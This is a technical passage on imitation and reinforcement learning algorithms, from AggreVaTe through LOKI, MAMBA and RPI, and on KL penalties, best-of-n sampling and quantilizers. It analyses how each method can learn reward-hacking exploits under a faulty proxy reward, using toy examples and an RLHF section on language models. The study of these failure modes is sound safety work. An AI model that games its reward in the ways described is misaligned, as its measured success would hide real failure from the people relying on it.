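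Even the smaller proxy can do damage when an episode starts elsewhere. At a proxy reward of 1.2 per step, staying on the verge has a proxy advantage of 0.2, so a policy that has learned from verge states will stay there. If an episode began on the verge, the expert would return and earn a true reward of 9, while AggreVaTe's policy would earn 0.

The protection also requires the proxy to be right during the expert's recovery. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a reward of 1.2 for every decision that starts or ends on the verge, including the decision to return. A single swerve then earns 2.4 by the time the car is back on the road, 0.4 more than driving. AggreVaTe swerves immediately and again earns a true return of 0.

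However, correcting the proxy on the expert's own states helps more under AggreVaTe than under full optimisation. If the proxy for swerving is set to 0 and staying is left at 1.2, the policy that maximises the proxy still leaves the road. Under AggreVaTe, a swerve then has an advantage of −2, or −1 at the last decision, so the policy always drives. Designers would have to check the proxy on the expert's states, on every one-step deviation from them and on the expert's recovery from each deviation. That set is much smaller than everything a policy could reach, but it grows whenever a deviation looks better than the expert's action under the proxy and the learner moves to new states.

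### The ceiling of one-step improvement

The expert's continuation blocks real improvements in the same way it blocks exploits. Suppose the verge is a better road and its true value is 1.2. AggreVaTe computes the same advantages as before and earns 10.2, although a policy that moves over at once earns 12. The recorded costs do not distinguish this case from the case where the proxy is faulty.

Sun and colleagues explained in 2018 that AggreVaTe can guarantee only a policy as good as the expert or, with a rich enough policy class, one that improves on the expert by single deviations. They describe it as optimising only the first step of a shaped cost, with the expert's value function as the potential. If the expert is optimal, one step is enough, because the potential already accounts for the future costs.

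If the value estimate differs from the optimal value by ε, the resulting policy can fall short of the optimum by an amount proportional to γε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. The proof constructs a problem in which the estimated values are close to the optimal ones but rank the actions differently, so the policy repeatedly chooses the wrong action. Looking further ahead raises the best performance the learner can reach, but also exposes it to exploits that need more than one deviation.

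### When the expert's cost-to-go misleads

AggreVaTe can learn a poor policy even from the true cost, because the expert's cost-to-go is calculated as if the expert will finish the episode, but after training the learner has to finish it alone. Ross and Bagnell's example is a narrow road between cliffs that the expert can drive and the learner cannot.

Suppose the expert incurs a total cost of 2 on the narrow road and 3 on a longer, safe one. The costs recorded at the fork favour the narrow road by 1, so the learner takes it and later falls. Theorem 2.1 still holds, but ε_class is large because no policy in the class can match the expert's low-cost actions between the cliffs. The extra term G is zero because the reward contains no error. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a robotic example of the same problem, in which a manipulator may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch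 that a person would use to insert it.

Their completeness condition is a response to a lower bound for this setting. The construction used to prove the bound shows that an expert's costs can be useless even when a good policy exists. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) contains an early version of the bound, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* sketches the proof. Each episode moves down a binary tree, and each policy in the learner's class is a fixed list of left and right turns. One list leads to a reward of 1. Other paths end in a random state out of about 2ᵀ, where the expert knows which of two actions earns the reward.

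The expert can thus earn 1 after any early turn, so its Q-values are the same for left and right and don't help the learner choose between them. The learner must either search for the one good list or learn the correct action in a vast number of final states. The problem is hard even though the class contains a policy, the good list, that earns as much as the expert. AggreVaTe's much smaller episode count applies only when the expert belongs to the class, an assumption that *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* considers unreasonable when human annotators advise a neural network.

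### Policies that get worse from round to round

Theorem 2.1 guarantees that some policy in the sequence is good. Developers often keep the last one, which has seen the most data, rather than test all N. Cheng and Boots use a two-step problem to show that keeping the last policy can fail badly. The policy chooses a number x and plays it at both steps. The first step has zero cost and moves the system to the state θx. The second step's cost is the squared distance between that state and x. Playing x = 0 is optimal because its total cost is zero.

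The expert always plays the current state, so its second step has zero cost from any state. AggreVaTe therefore does not penalize the first step. At the second step, it moves x towards the states that earlier policies reached, and each new x is θ times the average of all previous values. With θ = 10 and a first guess of 1, the sequence is 1, 10, 55, 220, and the cost rises from 81 to about 3.9 million. If θ is below 1, the sequence shrinks towards 0.

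In general, θ measures how strongly a change of policy affects the training loss through the visited states, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. When θ is below 1, the policies converge, and the gap between the last policy's error and the error allowed by the policy class shrinks at a rate of N^(2(θ−1)). Cheng and Boots prove that this rate is the best possible for AggreVaTe in general.

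Letting the expert take a fixed share of the steps during data collection can restore convergence, but the share may have to be very high. For θ = 10 and two steps, the convergence condition requires about 95%, which makes the penalty in the bound larger than the worst possible loss. A regularisation term that keeps the policy close to the expert also restores convergence, but its weight must exceed θ − 1, or 9 in this case, and it may multiply the class error by about 10. Adding demonstrations from the expert's own states can reduce this multiplier. All of these results hold for the cost used in training, so a convergent sequence of policies may still converge to one that exploits a proxy.

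### AggreVaTeD and neural networks

The original AggreVaTe solves a larger training problem in every round, which becomes slow for neural networks. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) replaces this with gradient steps on the latest episodes. Each step raises or lowers the log-probability of an action in proportion to the expert's advantage for it. An ordinary policy gradient has the same form but uses the learner's own advantage. The original proof does not cover this version because the loss is not convex in a neural network's parameters.

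In simulated control tasks, the learned policies beat their experts by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, 5.8% at swinging up a two-link pendulum and 13.7% at walking. On a hopping robot, they reached 97% of the expert's performance. These figures are for the best policy found so far, not the last one, and AggreVaTe's theoretical guarantee also applies to the best policy. In parsing handwritten algebra, with data limited to 400 sets of equations, a recurrent network trained with AggreVaTeD attached 92.4% of symbols correctly, against 83.2% for an earlier DAgger system with a different type of model. Each test scored the policies by the same measure that supplied the training costs, so none of them shows what happens when the cost is wrong.

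Sun and colleagues also explain why an expert's costs can make learning much faster. In a binary tree with S states and rewards only at the leaves, any reinforcement learner's total regret over N episodes is at least of order √(SN). With exact costs from an optimal expert, AggreVaTe's regret is only of order log S, because it can compare the two branches at a node and discard half of the remaining tree. If the costs are noisy but right on average, a more cautious update still learns quickly. But if a proxy ranks the branches wrongly at the root, the learner discards the half that contains the truly best leaf and never samples it again.

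## Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning

AggreVaTe lets the expert finish every episode, so it finds only improvements that increase the total reward after one deviation. Four other algorithms loosen this restriction. LOLS sometimes lets the learner finish the episode, and NRPI always does. THOR delays the expert's takeover by a fixed number of steps. LOKI imitates the expert for a short, random time and then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. All four can reach better policies than AggreVaTe can, but with a faulty proxy they can also reach exploits that AggreVaTe would miss.

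### A second round of improvement

In the road-and-verge example with the proxy of 1.2, the expert protects the learner for exactly one round. AggreVaTe's policy drives nine times and then swerves, so its true return is 9. It would also stay on the verge if it got there earlier.

Suppose the designers treat this policy as the new expert and improve on it once more. The old expert went back to the road after a swerve, so swerving at the first decision earned 1.2, then 8 after the trip back, or 9.2 in total. The new expert doesn't go back, so the same swerve now earns 12, while driving earns 10.2. The second policy therefore leaves the road at once, and its true return is 0.

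Policy iteration, a classical reinforcement learning method, repeats this step until no change of action raises the return. Here it reaches the best policy for the proxy after two rounds. If the verge were truly worth 1.2 per step, that policy would also be the best one for the true reward.

### Who finishes the episode

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, designed LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) for cases where the expert is poor. They give the example of a website whose landing page follows hand-written rules. A learner that is almost as good as those rules is useless, because the owner can keep using the rules.

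LOLS builds an output, such as the parse of a sentence, in T decisions. For each training example and each step t, it does the following:

1. Run the current policy up to step t.
2. Try every available action in the state it has reached.
3. After each action, let the expert finish with probability β, and otherwise let the current policy finish.
4. Record how much worse each action turned out than the best one.

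An online learner then updates the policy on the T resulting examples. With β = 1 the method is almost the same as AggreVaTe, and with β = 0 it is reinforcement learning without the expert's help.

The learner's own continuations matter because a good action can look bad when a bad expert takes over after it. Chang and colleagues construct a problem in which one action leads to a loss of 1 and another to a slightly higher loss if the expert finishes. The second action would lead to a far lower loss if the learner finished, but a method that always lets the expert finish never measures that loss.

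The guarantee for LOLS combines a comparison with the expert and a form of local optimality. Let π̄ pick one of the learned policies at random for each episode. Let Dₜ be the most that π̄ could gain by changing only its decision at step t and then continuing as before. With losses turned back into rewards, Chang and colleagues prove that

β·(J(expert) − J(π̄)) + (1−β)·(D₁ + … + D_T) ≤ T·δ,

where δ is the average amount by which the learned decisions fall short of the best ones. No Dₜ can be negative. If δ is small, π̄ is therefore either close to the expert's level and close to locally optimal, or substantially better than the expert.

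With β between 0 and 1, δ may stay above zero even if the policy class contains every policy, because the learner has to choose an action without knowing whether it or the expert will finish, and the best action may depend on which one does. Chang and colleagues also describe a problem with two actions per step in which any algorithm that moves from a policy to one of its single deviations needs on the order of 2ᵀ updates to reach local optimality.

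If the training loss is a proxy, only the comparison with the expert carries over. With T·G(π̄) again standing for the extra reward error that π̄ collects compared with the expert, dropping the Dₜ from the inequality gives

J(π̄) ≥ J(expert) − T·δ/β − T·G(π̄)

for the true reward. A smaller β weakens this bound and also gives the learner more opportunity to raise G.

The Dₜ measure local optimality under the proxy and do not bound the true loss. In the road example, the policy that swerves and stays has Dₜ = 0 at every step under the proxy. Even computing the Dₜ from the true reward would give a sum of only 1, although this policy earns 10 less than the expert. The sum is small because after any single correction the policy swerves again or stays on the verge.

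LOLS mixes the two continuations, and the mix determines how much of the expert's protection it keeps. Suppose the current policy is the one AggreVaTe found. A swerve at the first decision then earns 9.2 on the proxy if the expert finishes the episode and 12 if the learner does, while driving earns 10 or 10.2. If each finishes half the episodes (β = 0.5), swerving averages 10.6 and driving 10.1, so the training data favour swerving. Driving would average more only if the expert finished more than about 70% of the episodes.

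NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), the second algorithm of Ross and Bagnell, swaps the roles of the expert and the current policy in AggreVaTe. It samples a state from those the expert visits, tries an action there, and lets the current policy finish the episode. The learner then trains on the recorded costs from all rounds. Ross and Bagnell suggest NRPI when no policy in the class is as good as the expert, or when the designers have only a collection of important states. They analyse it but do not test it.

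The bound for NRPI includes a penalty for the distance between the sampled states and the states that the comparison policy visits. If the expert belongs to the policy class and supplies the states, this penalty is zero when the comparison policy is the expert. In the limit, NRPI then does at least as well as the expert on the training reward and falls short of the expert by at most T·G(π̄) on the true reward. The distance term restricts only the comparison policies that the theorem covers, so the learned policy may still visit states far from the sampled ones.

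NRPI also trains the learner only in states that the expert visits. In the road example, the outcome therefore depends on what the initial policy does on the verge. If it returns to the road, NRPI learns to drive nine times and swerve once, for a true return of 9. If it stays on the verge, swerving always looks better than driving, and the true return is 0. Ideally, Ross and Bagnell would shift the sampled states towards those that the best policy in the class visits, but they note that no known method can guarantee this.

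Chang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing an episode between expert and learner. The table gives the percentage of words in newspaper test sentences that a parser attached to the correct parent. LOLS used β = 0.5. The suboptimal expert made a good choice when one was obvious and otherwise chose arbitrarily, while the bad expert always chose arbitrarily.

| Who starts, who finishes | Optimal expert | Suboptimal expert | Bad expert |
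|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, expert | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner, either (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner, learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| Expert, learner | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |

The last row uses the same division as NRPI and does worst with the poor experts, presumably because the parser was not trained to recover from its own mistakes. A bad expert hardly hurts LOLS, but its mixture lowers accuracy when the expert is optimal. In part-of-speech tagging, LOLS reached 94.1% accuracy, against 95.6% when the expert always finished.

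These tests used the same kind of loss for training and scoring, so they show that LOLS can overcome a bad expert but not how it behaves under a bad loss. The website example would be a harder case. Chang and colleagues extend LOLS to settings where the system receives only the loss of the one output it shows, and suggest deriving that loss from user feedback. Their theorem for this setting treats the feedback signal as the loss itself, so a click counts as success even if the page serves the user badly.

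### Looking several steps ahead

Sun and colleagues proposed THOR (Truncated Horizon Policy Search), a method between AggreVaTe and full reinforcement learning. The learner maximises its reward over the next k steps plus the expert's estimated value in the state it then reaches. With k = 1, this is AggreVaTe's objective. As k grows without limit, the expert's value drops out and the objective becomes the total reward.

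The guarantee concerns the distance from the best policy for the training reward. Suppose the estimated values differ from the optimal ones by at most ε, and γ is the discount factor. If one policy is optimal for the k-step objective from every state, its shortfall is at most

2·γᵏ·ε/(1−γᵏ).

The proof compares this policy with the optimal one over k steps. The value estimate at the end can be too high for one plan and too low for the other, so the policy can lose up to 2γᵏε. The same argument applies from the state reached after k steps, and the losses form a geometric series. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε for k = 1, about 19ε for k = 10 and about 3ε for k = 50.

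Suppose the car in the road example plans k steps ahead under the proxy, takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again at the next decision. As k increases, the car first loses a little true return and then loses all of it.

| Lookahead k | Behaviour | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives 9 times, then swerves | 9 | 10.2 |
| 2 | drives 8 times, then swerves and stays | 8 | 10.4 |
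| 3 | drives 7 times, then swerves and stays | 7 | 10.6 |
| 4 | drives 6 times, then swerves and stays | 6 | 10.8 |
| 5 | indifferent until 5 decisions are left | 5 if it prefers driving, 0 if it prefers swerving | 11 or 12 |
| 6 or more | swerves at once and stays | 0 | 12 |

When more than k decisions are left, the expert takes over when the plan ends. A plan that swerves and stays on the verge for k steps earns 0.2 more per step than driving, but the expert then has to use a decision worth 1 to get back. The net gain is 0.2k − 1, which is negative up to k = 4, zero at k = 5 and positive from k = 6.

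Once only k decisions are left, the plan reaches the end of the episode, so the car doesn't have to return to the road. Swerving then always earns more reward, so for k up to 4 the car drives 10 − k times and spends the rest of the episode on the verge. In general, if an exploit gains g reward per step and recovering from it loses c, looking k steps ahead makes the exploit worthwhile as soon as k·g exceeds c, so a larger c requires a longer lookahead.

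The theorem doesn't cover this planner, because no single policy is optimal for the k-step objective from every state. With k = 4 and five decisions left, the best plan is to drive four times, but one step later, with four decisions left, the best plan is to swerve immediately.

When the proxy is faulty, the theorem gives the wrong guidance for improving the true reward. Its ε measures the gap between the expert's estimated values and the best values under the proxy. A careful driver counts as suboptimal by this measure because the proxy assigns the verge more reward than the driver earns. Under the theorem, this calls for a longer lookahead, which in the example brings the exploit within the planning horizon. A bound relative to the expert still holds after subtracting T·G, but nothing in THOR keeps G small as k grows.

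Sun and colleagues tested THOR on seven simulated control tasks with 25 random seeds each. They first trained an expert with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Then they estimated the expert's value function from recorded runs and discarded the expert. They compared THOR with TRPO and with AggreVaTeD, which corresponds to k = 1.

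On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing up and earns no reward until it succeeds, THOR learned faster than TRPO with several values of the lookahead k. When Sun and colleagues limited episodes to 200 steps, THOR with k = 50 and k = 100 significantly outperformed TRPO. On the four tasks with continuous actions, including Hopper and Swimmer, THOR needed a k of about 20–30% of the horizon to do well. AggreVaTeD learned very little on these tasks because the value estimate was poor outside the states in the recorded runs.

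### Imitate first, then follow the gradient

LOKI (Locally Optimal search after K-step Imitation) does not mix the two kinds of learning. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, run it as follows:

1. Choose a random number K between a lower limit and an upper limit, with a probability proportional to Kᵈ.
2. For K updates, run the current policy, ask the expert about the states it visits, and move the policy closer to the expert.
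3. From then on, update the policy with a policy gradient on the training reward.

As with AggreVaTe, the theory guarantees good average performance over the imitation rounds but not in any particular round. If K is random, the expected return at the switch is a weighted average over the rounds, which the theory can bound. A positive d favours later rounds. For instance, if K ranges from 10 to 20 and d = 3, K = 20 is eight times as likely as K = 10.

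In terms of rewards, the first theorem for LOKI reads

J(π_K) ≥ J(expert) − Δ

in expectation. Δ contains an error due to the limits of the policy class, a term that shrinks as 2⁻ᵈ, and a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to the upper limit on K. A few dozen imitation steps can therefore be enough. The second theorem adds the progress made after the switch. Each sufficiently small gradient step raises the return by an amount proportional to the squared size of the gradient, minus a term for sampling noise. Cheng and colleagues conclude that LOKI does almost as well as a policy gradient that starts from the expert itself, and that under further assumptions it approaches a local optimum on average.

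The imitation loss is the KL divergence from the expert's action distribution to the learner's. It contains no reward, but it can still bound the true loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner gives the expert's action probability p. The KL divergence is then −log p, which is at least 1 − p, the probability that the learner deviates from the expert. Multiplying the divergence by u, the largest true loss from one deviation, gives an upper bound on the expected true loss of the decision.

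Like DAgger's guarantee, the guarantee for π_K holds for every reward, with Δ computed using that reward's own u. If the expert randomises, Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

After the switch, the theorem guarantees progress only on the proxy reward used for training. The true return changes by the gain on the proxy minus the increase in the reward error that the policy collects, and LOKI does not limit that increase. π_K is the last policy with a guarantee that does not depend on the proxy. Designers who keep a copy of π_K can compare later policies with it and go back to it if the true return has fallen.

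In the road example, the outcome of the gradient phase depends on small flaws in the imitation. A policy that cannot see how many decisions are left remains on the road if it copies the expert exactly. Swerving more often would lower the proxy return as long as the policy goes back to the road at once, and since the car never visits the verge, the gradient contains no information about staying there.

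If the policy occasionally swerves, by mistake or through random exploration, staying on the verge for another step gains 0.2, so the gradient raises the probability of staying. In a long episode, swerving itself increases the expected total reward once that probability exceeds 0.8, because the car then stays for more than four further steps on average and the extra 0.2 per step outweighs the initial loss of 0.8. Swerving and staying then reinforce each other until the policy has left the road permanently. Whether this happens depends on how quickly training removes the occasional swerves.

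Cheng and colleagues tested LOKI on five simulated tasks, again with 25 seeds. The expert was a TRPO policy whose training they had stopped early.

| Task | Updates that produced the expert | Upper limit on LOKI's imitation steps | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Hopper | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| 2D Walker | 100 | 25 | 200 |
| 3D Walker | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 100 | 25 | 500 |

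Pure imitation reached the expert's level quickly, for example after 15 updates on 2D Walker, but did not exceed it. LOKI improved as fast at first, kept improving after the switch, and eventually matched TRPO that started from the expert's policy. It could make large updates during imitation, when the gradient had little noise, but needed smaller ones afterwards.

The comparison also included THOR and SLOLS, a simplified LOLS that averages the policy gradient with AggreVaTeD's gradient. Both exceeded the expert on Pendulum and Reacher, but on Hopper and the two walkers they did worse than TRPO, which used no expert. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the estimate of the expert's value function, which they fitted only to the expert's runs.

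On those runs the estimate explained between 97.2% and 98.9% of the variance. The fit was best on Hopper, where both methods failed, and worst on Pendulum and Reacher, where they succeeded. The failure therefore came from an error outside the expert's states, and a reward error there would have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues had obtained good results with THOR on Hopper, but they used a different physics engine and an expert trained to convergence.

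Neither set of experiments tested reward misspecification. Cheng and colleagues scored all policies on the reward supplied with the tasks, which was also the training reward. Sun and colleagues added the expert's value estimate to the reward during training, but derived this training signal from the same reward that they reported.

### Choosing an expert state by state

Designers may have several experts, each good in different situations. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) describes a problem in which two experts earn the same mediocre return, but switching between them at the right moment is optimal. The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, estimates each expert's value in each state and uses the highest estimate as the baseline to improve on.

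During training, the learner acts until a random time, and then a randomly chosen expert finishes the episode, which provides data for estimating that expert's value. The learner then runs a full episode, and a policy gradient raises the probability of actions that do better than the baseline, which is the best expert's value. Ignoring the limits of the policy class, estimation bias and noise, the best learned policy earns at least the baseline averaged over starting states, plus the gain from improving on it by one step.

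MAMBA uses a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to set how far the learner looks ahead. It averages over lookaheads of every length, multiplying the weight by λ for each extra step. With one expert, λ = 0 gives AggreVaTe and λ = 1 gives full reinforcement learning. A higher λ allows larger improvements but makes the gradient noisier.

In a long version of the road example, swerving and then staying on the verge has a weighted advantage of 0.2/(1−λ) − 1 over the expert's value. This advantage is positive when λ exceeds 0.8, so the exploit becomes attractive, as it does under THOR with more than five steps.

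Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated tasks with partly trained experts, whose scores ranged from 9 to 87 on CartPole and from 776 to 1,051 on Ant. With the best CartPole expert alone, λ = 0 learned faster than a plain policy gradient but did not reach the optimum. Setting λ = 0.9 gave the highest return, and λ = 0.5 did worst.

With λ = 0.9, MAMBA beat both AggreVaTeD and the policy gradient on all four tasks. Adding weaker experts could speed up learning further, but the benefit shrank on the more complex tasks because MAMBA had to estimate more value functions from the same amount of data. These experiments again used the tasks' own reward for both training and scoring.

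MAMBA uses the reward to choose an expert, so no part of its bound is independent of the reward, unlike the part of LOKI's bound that covers imitation. If the proxy reward is wrong by at most e everywhere, the highest expert value is wrong by at most Te, and the loss under the true reward is again at most 2Te. If the error is larger in places, taking the highest value favours whichever expert's value the proxy overestimates.

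In the road example, suppose the designers add a second expert that always swerves and stays on the verge. Its proxy return from the start is 12, compared with 10 for the careful driver. Adding it raises the baseline in MAMBA's bound from 10 to 12, and with exact values the learner leaves the road immediately. The learner's true return is then 0, whereas the careful driver's is 10.

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) adds the learner to the set of experts. Its algorithm, RPI (Robust Policy Improvement), imitates an expert only in states where that expert's estimated value is higher than the learner's. Elsewhere it improves on the learner's own policy, and without any experts it becomes plain reinforcement learning. This addresses a weakness of MAMBA, which keeps using the best expert in a state even after the learner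 has surpassed it.

The bound has the same form as MAMBA's, but the baseline also includes the learner's policy from an earlier round. The baseline can therefore rise during training, and it never falls below the best expert's value. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on eight simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World.

With a faulty proxy, the rising baseline automatically produces the second round of improvement. Suppose the learner has reached AggreVaTe's policy on the road. With n decisions left, the proxy values the learner at n + 0.2 on the road and 1.2n on the verge, and the expert at n and n − 1. The learner's value is higher in both places at every step, so RPI stops using the expert. After the next exact improvement, the learner leaves the road at the first decision.

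## Penalising distance from a reference policy

Once LOKI switches to reinforcement learning, nothing keeps its policy close to the expert's. Language model developers, by contrast, commonly save the imitation policy as a reference and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference. The distance between the two policies limits how far the true reward can fall, whatever is wrong with the proxy reward. This limit is informative only when the distance is small, and it gives little protection against rare disasters.

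### Imitation, then a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with imitation. Developers fine-tune a model pretrained on text to imitate responses people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This is behaviour cloning, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the writers are the expert. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to write responses that score highly on this reward model, which is the proxy.

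According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the penalty mainly serves to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, by keeping the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned. For a given prompt, the policy π maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a complete response, r̂(y) is its proxy reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that π writes.

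The best policy for this objective is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms of this formula and substitute them into the objective, which becomes β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. Raising a response's proxy reward by β therefore multiplies its odds against any other response by e, or about 2.7.

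For a given β, the distance from the reference policy depends on how much the policy can increase the proxy reward. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy must earn at least β·KL more proxy reward than the reference policy does. Its KL divergence is therefore at most its gain in proxy reward divided by β. Developers who want to control the distance directly often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note.

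### Three responses

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in one of three ways.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The proxy is accurate except on the exploit, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand attempts. The formula for π\* gives the following results.

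| Policy | KL (nats) | Probability of exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.277 | 0.209 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.198 | 0.954 | 0.161 |
| β = 0.25 | 6.55 | 0.963 | 2.920 | −0.93 |

Optimising the proxy mildly more than doubles the true reward, from 0.098 under the reference policy to a peak of about 0.247 at β = 0.67, because it mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones. When β falls below about 0.47, the true reward drops below that of the reference policy, which makes this a case of reward hacking. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so the decline can't be detected from the proxy reward alone.

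The change is abrupt because halving β squares the factor exp(r̂/β). For the exploit, this factor is 20 at β = 1, 403 at β = 0.5 and about 163,000 at β = 0.25. For the good response, it rises only from 2.7 to 55 over the same range. Once the factor is large enough to outweigh the exploit's rarity, the policy produces almost nothing else.

### What a budget of K nats guarantees

Suppose the trained policy ends up at most K nats from the reference policy. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses, to √(K/2). If the true reward of a response has range R (its highest possible value minus its lowest), it follows that

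J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) − R·√(K/2).

The proxy does not appear in this inequality, so the floor holds however wrong the proxy is. If a bound on supervised fine-tuning, such as that of Foster and colleagues, limits how far the reference policy falls short of the people it copies, adding R·√(K/2) to that bound limits how far the trained policy falls short of them.

The true reward in the example has a range of 2. At β = 1, the bound allows a fall of 0.46, although the true reward rises by 0.11. At β = 0.5, the bound allows a fall of 1.55. The bound is vacuous for K ≥ 2, because the permitted fall is then at least R.

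Two nats is a small KL divergence for a long response, because the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 400 tokens. The floor also concerns the average over prompts, and an average of 1 nat can come from 100 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) replaces the assumption that rewards have a limited range with a weaker one, since most reward models can output any number. If extreme rewards under the reference policy are as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected reward can rise by at most σ·√(2K). Applying this result to the negative of the true reward limits the fall in expected true reward to the same amount. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavier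 tails, even a tiny KL divergence may not limit the change.

A budget also limits how likely a rare event can become. Let p be the probability of some disastrous kind of response under the reference policy and q its probability under the trained one. Sorting responses only by whether the disaster occurs cannot increase the KL divergence, so

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ K.

The terms q·ln q and (1−q)·ln(1−q) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1−q)·ln(1−p) is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives

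q ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For p = 10⁻⁹, this limit is about 0.08 at K = 1 and 0.52 at K = 10. The simpler formula is slightly loose for small budgets, and solving the original inequality at K = 1 gives about 0.06. A policy reaches this tighter limit if it causes the disaster 6% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Keeping the probability below 1% requires a budget of about 0.15 nats.

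Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that a KL penalty ensures that very bad outcomes stay very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. The calculation supports this only for a tight limit on KL divergence, but they are right that a limit on total variation distance would be worse. A total variation limit of 0.08 would allow an 8% chance of a response that the reference policy never gives, whereas the KL divergence of a policy that ever gives such a response is infinite. A trained imitation rarely gives any response zero probability, and Cohen and colleagues show that a capable agent could exploit this.

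### Capping the probability ratio

A cap on probability ratios gives stronger protection than a limit on KL divergence, by the same argument that earlier turned a limit on visit frequencies into a limit on reward error. If no response is more than C times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, the expected amount of any harm is at most C times its value under the reference policy. Such a cap also keeps the KL divergence to at most ln C, but a limit on KL divergence does not cap the ratios. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy can have a probability above 10% under a policy within 2.3 nats (ln 10) of it, while a ratio cap of 10 keeps that probability to at most one in a hundred million.

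Jessica Taylor's quantilizer enforces a cap of this kind. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top share q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the reference probabilities. The cap is 1/q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

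In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A response can be returned only if it is among those n, so the chance of returning it is at most n times its probability under the reference policy.

Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 60,000 this bound is 10 nats. A general policy with that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster to 52%, while best-of-60,000 can raise it to at most 6 in 100,000. The bound can also overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows numerically that the exact divergence levels off once n is large relative to the number of possible responses. In the three-response example, the exact divergence cannot exceed ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, although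 the bound keeps growing with n.

Both methods do much better in that example than the KL penalty does.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Probability of exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Best of 38 | 2.19 | 0.037 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.56 | 0.632 | 2.26 | −0.26 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.010 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.100 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

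At 2.2 nats, the KL-penalised policy has a true reward of about −0.02, compared with 0.91 for best-of-38. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of responses, so their behaviour would not change if the exploit's proxy reward were 1.1 instead of 3. The KL-penalised policy does worse because it raises the exploit's probability exponentially in that proxy reward. The example favours methods that use only the ranking, since the one overrated response is rare and the proxy orders the other two correctly.

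*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states Taylor's guarantee in terms of the proxy. If the proxy reward is never below the true reward, and exceeds it by at most k on average over the demonstrated behaviour, then the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. In the example, the exploit's proxy reward exceeds its true reward by 4, and the reference policy produces the exploit with probability 0.001, so k is 0.004. With q = 0.1, the bound is 1.02 − 0.04 = 0.98, which equals the true reward in the table.

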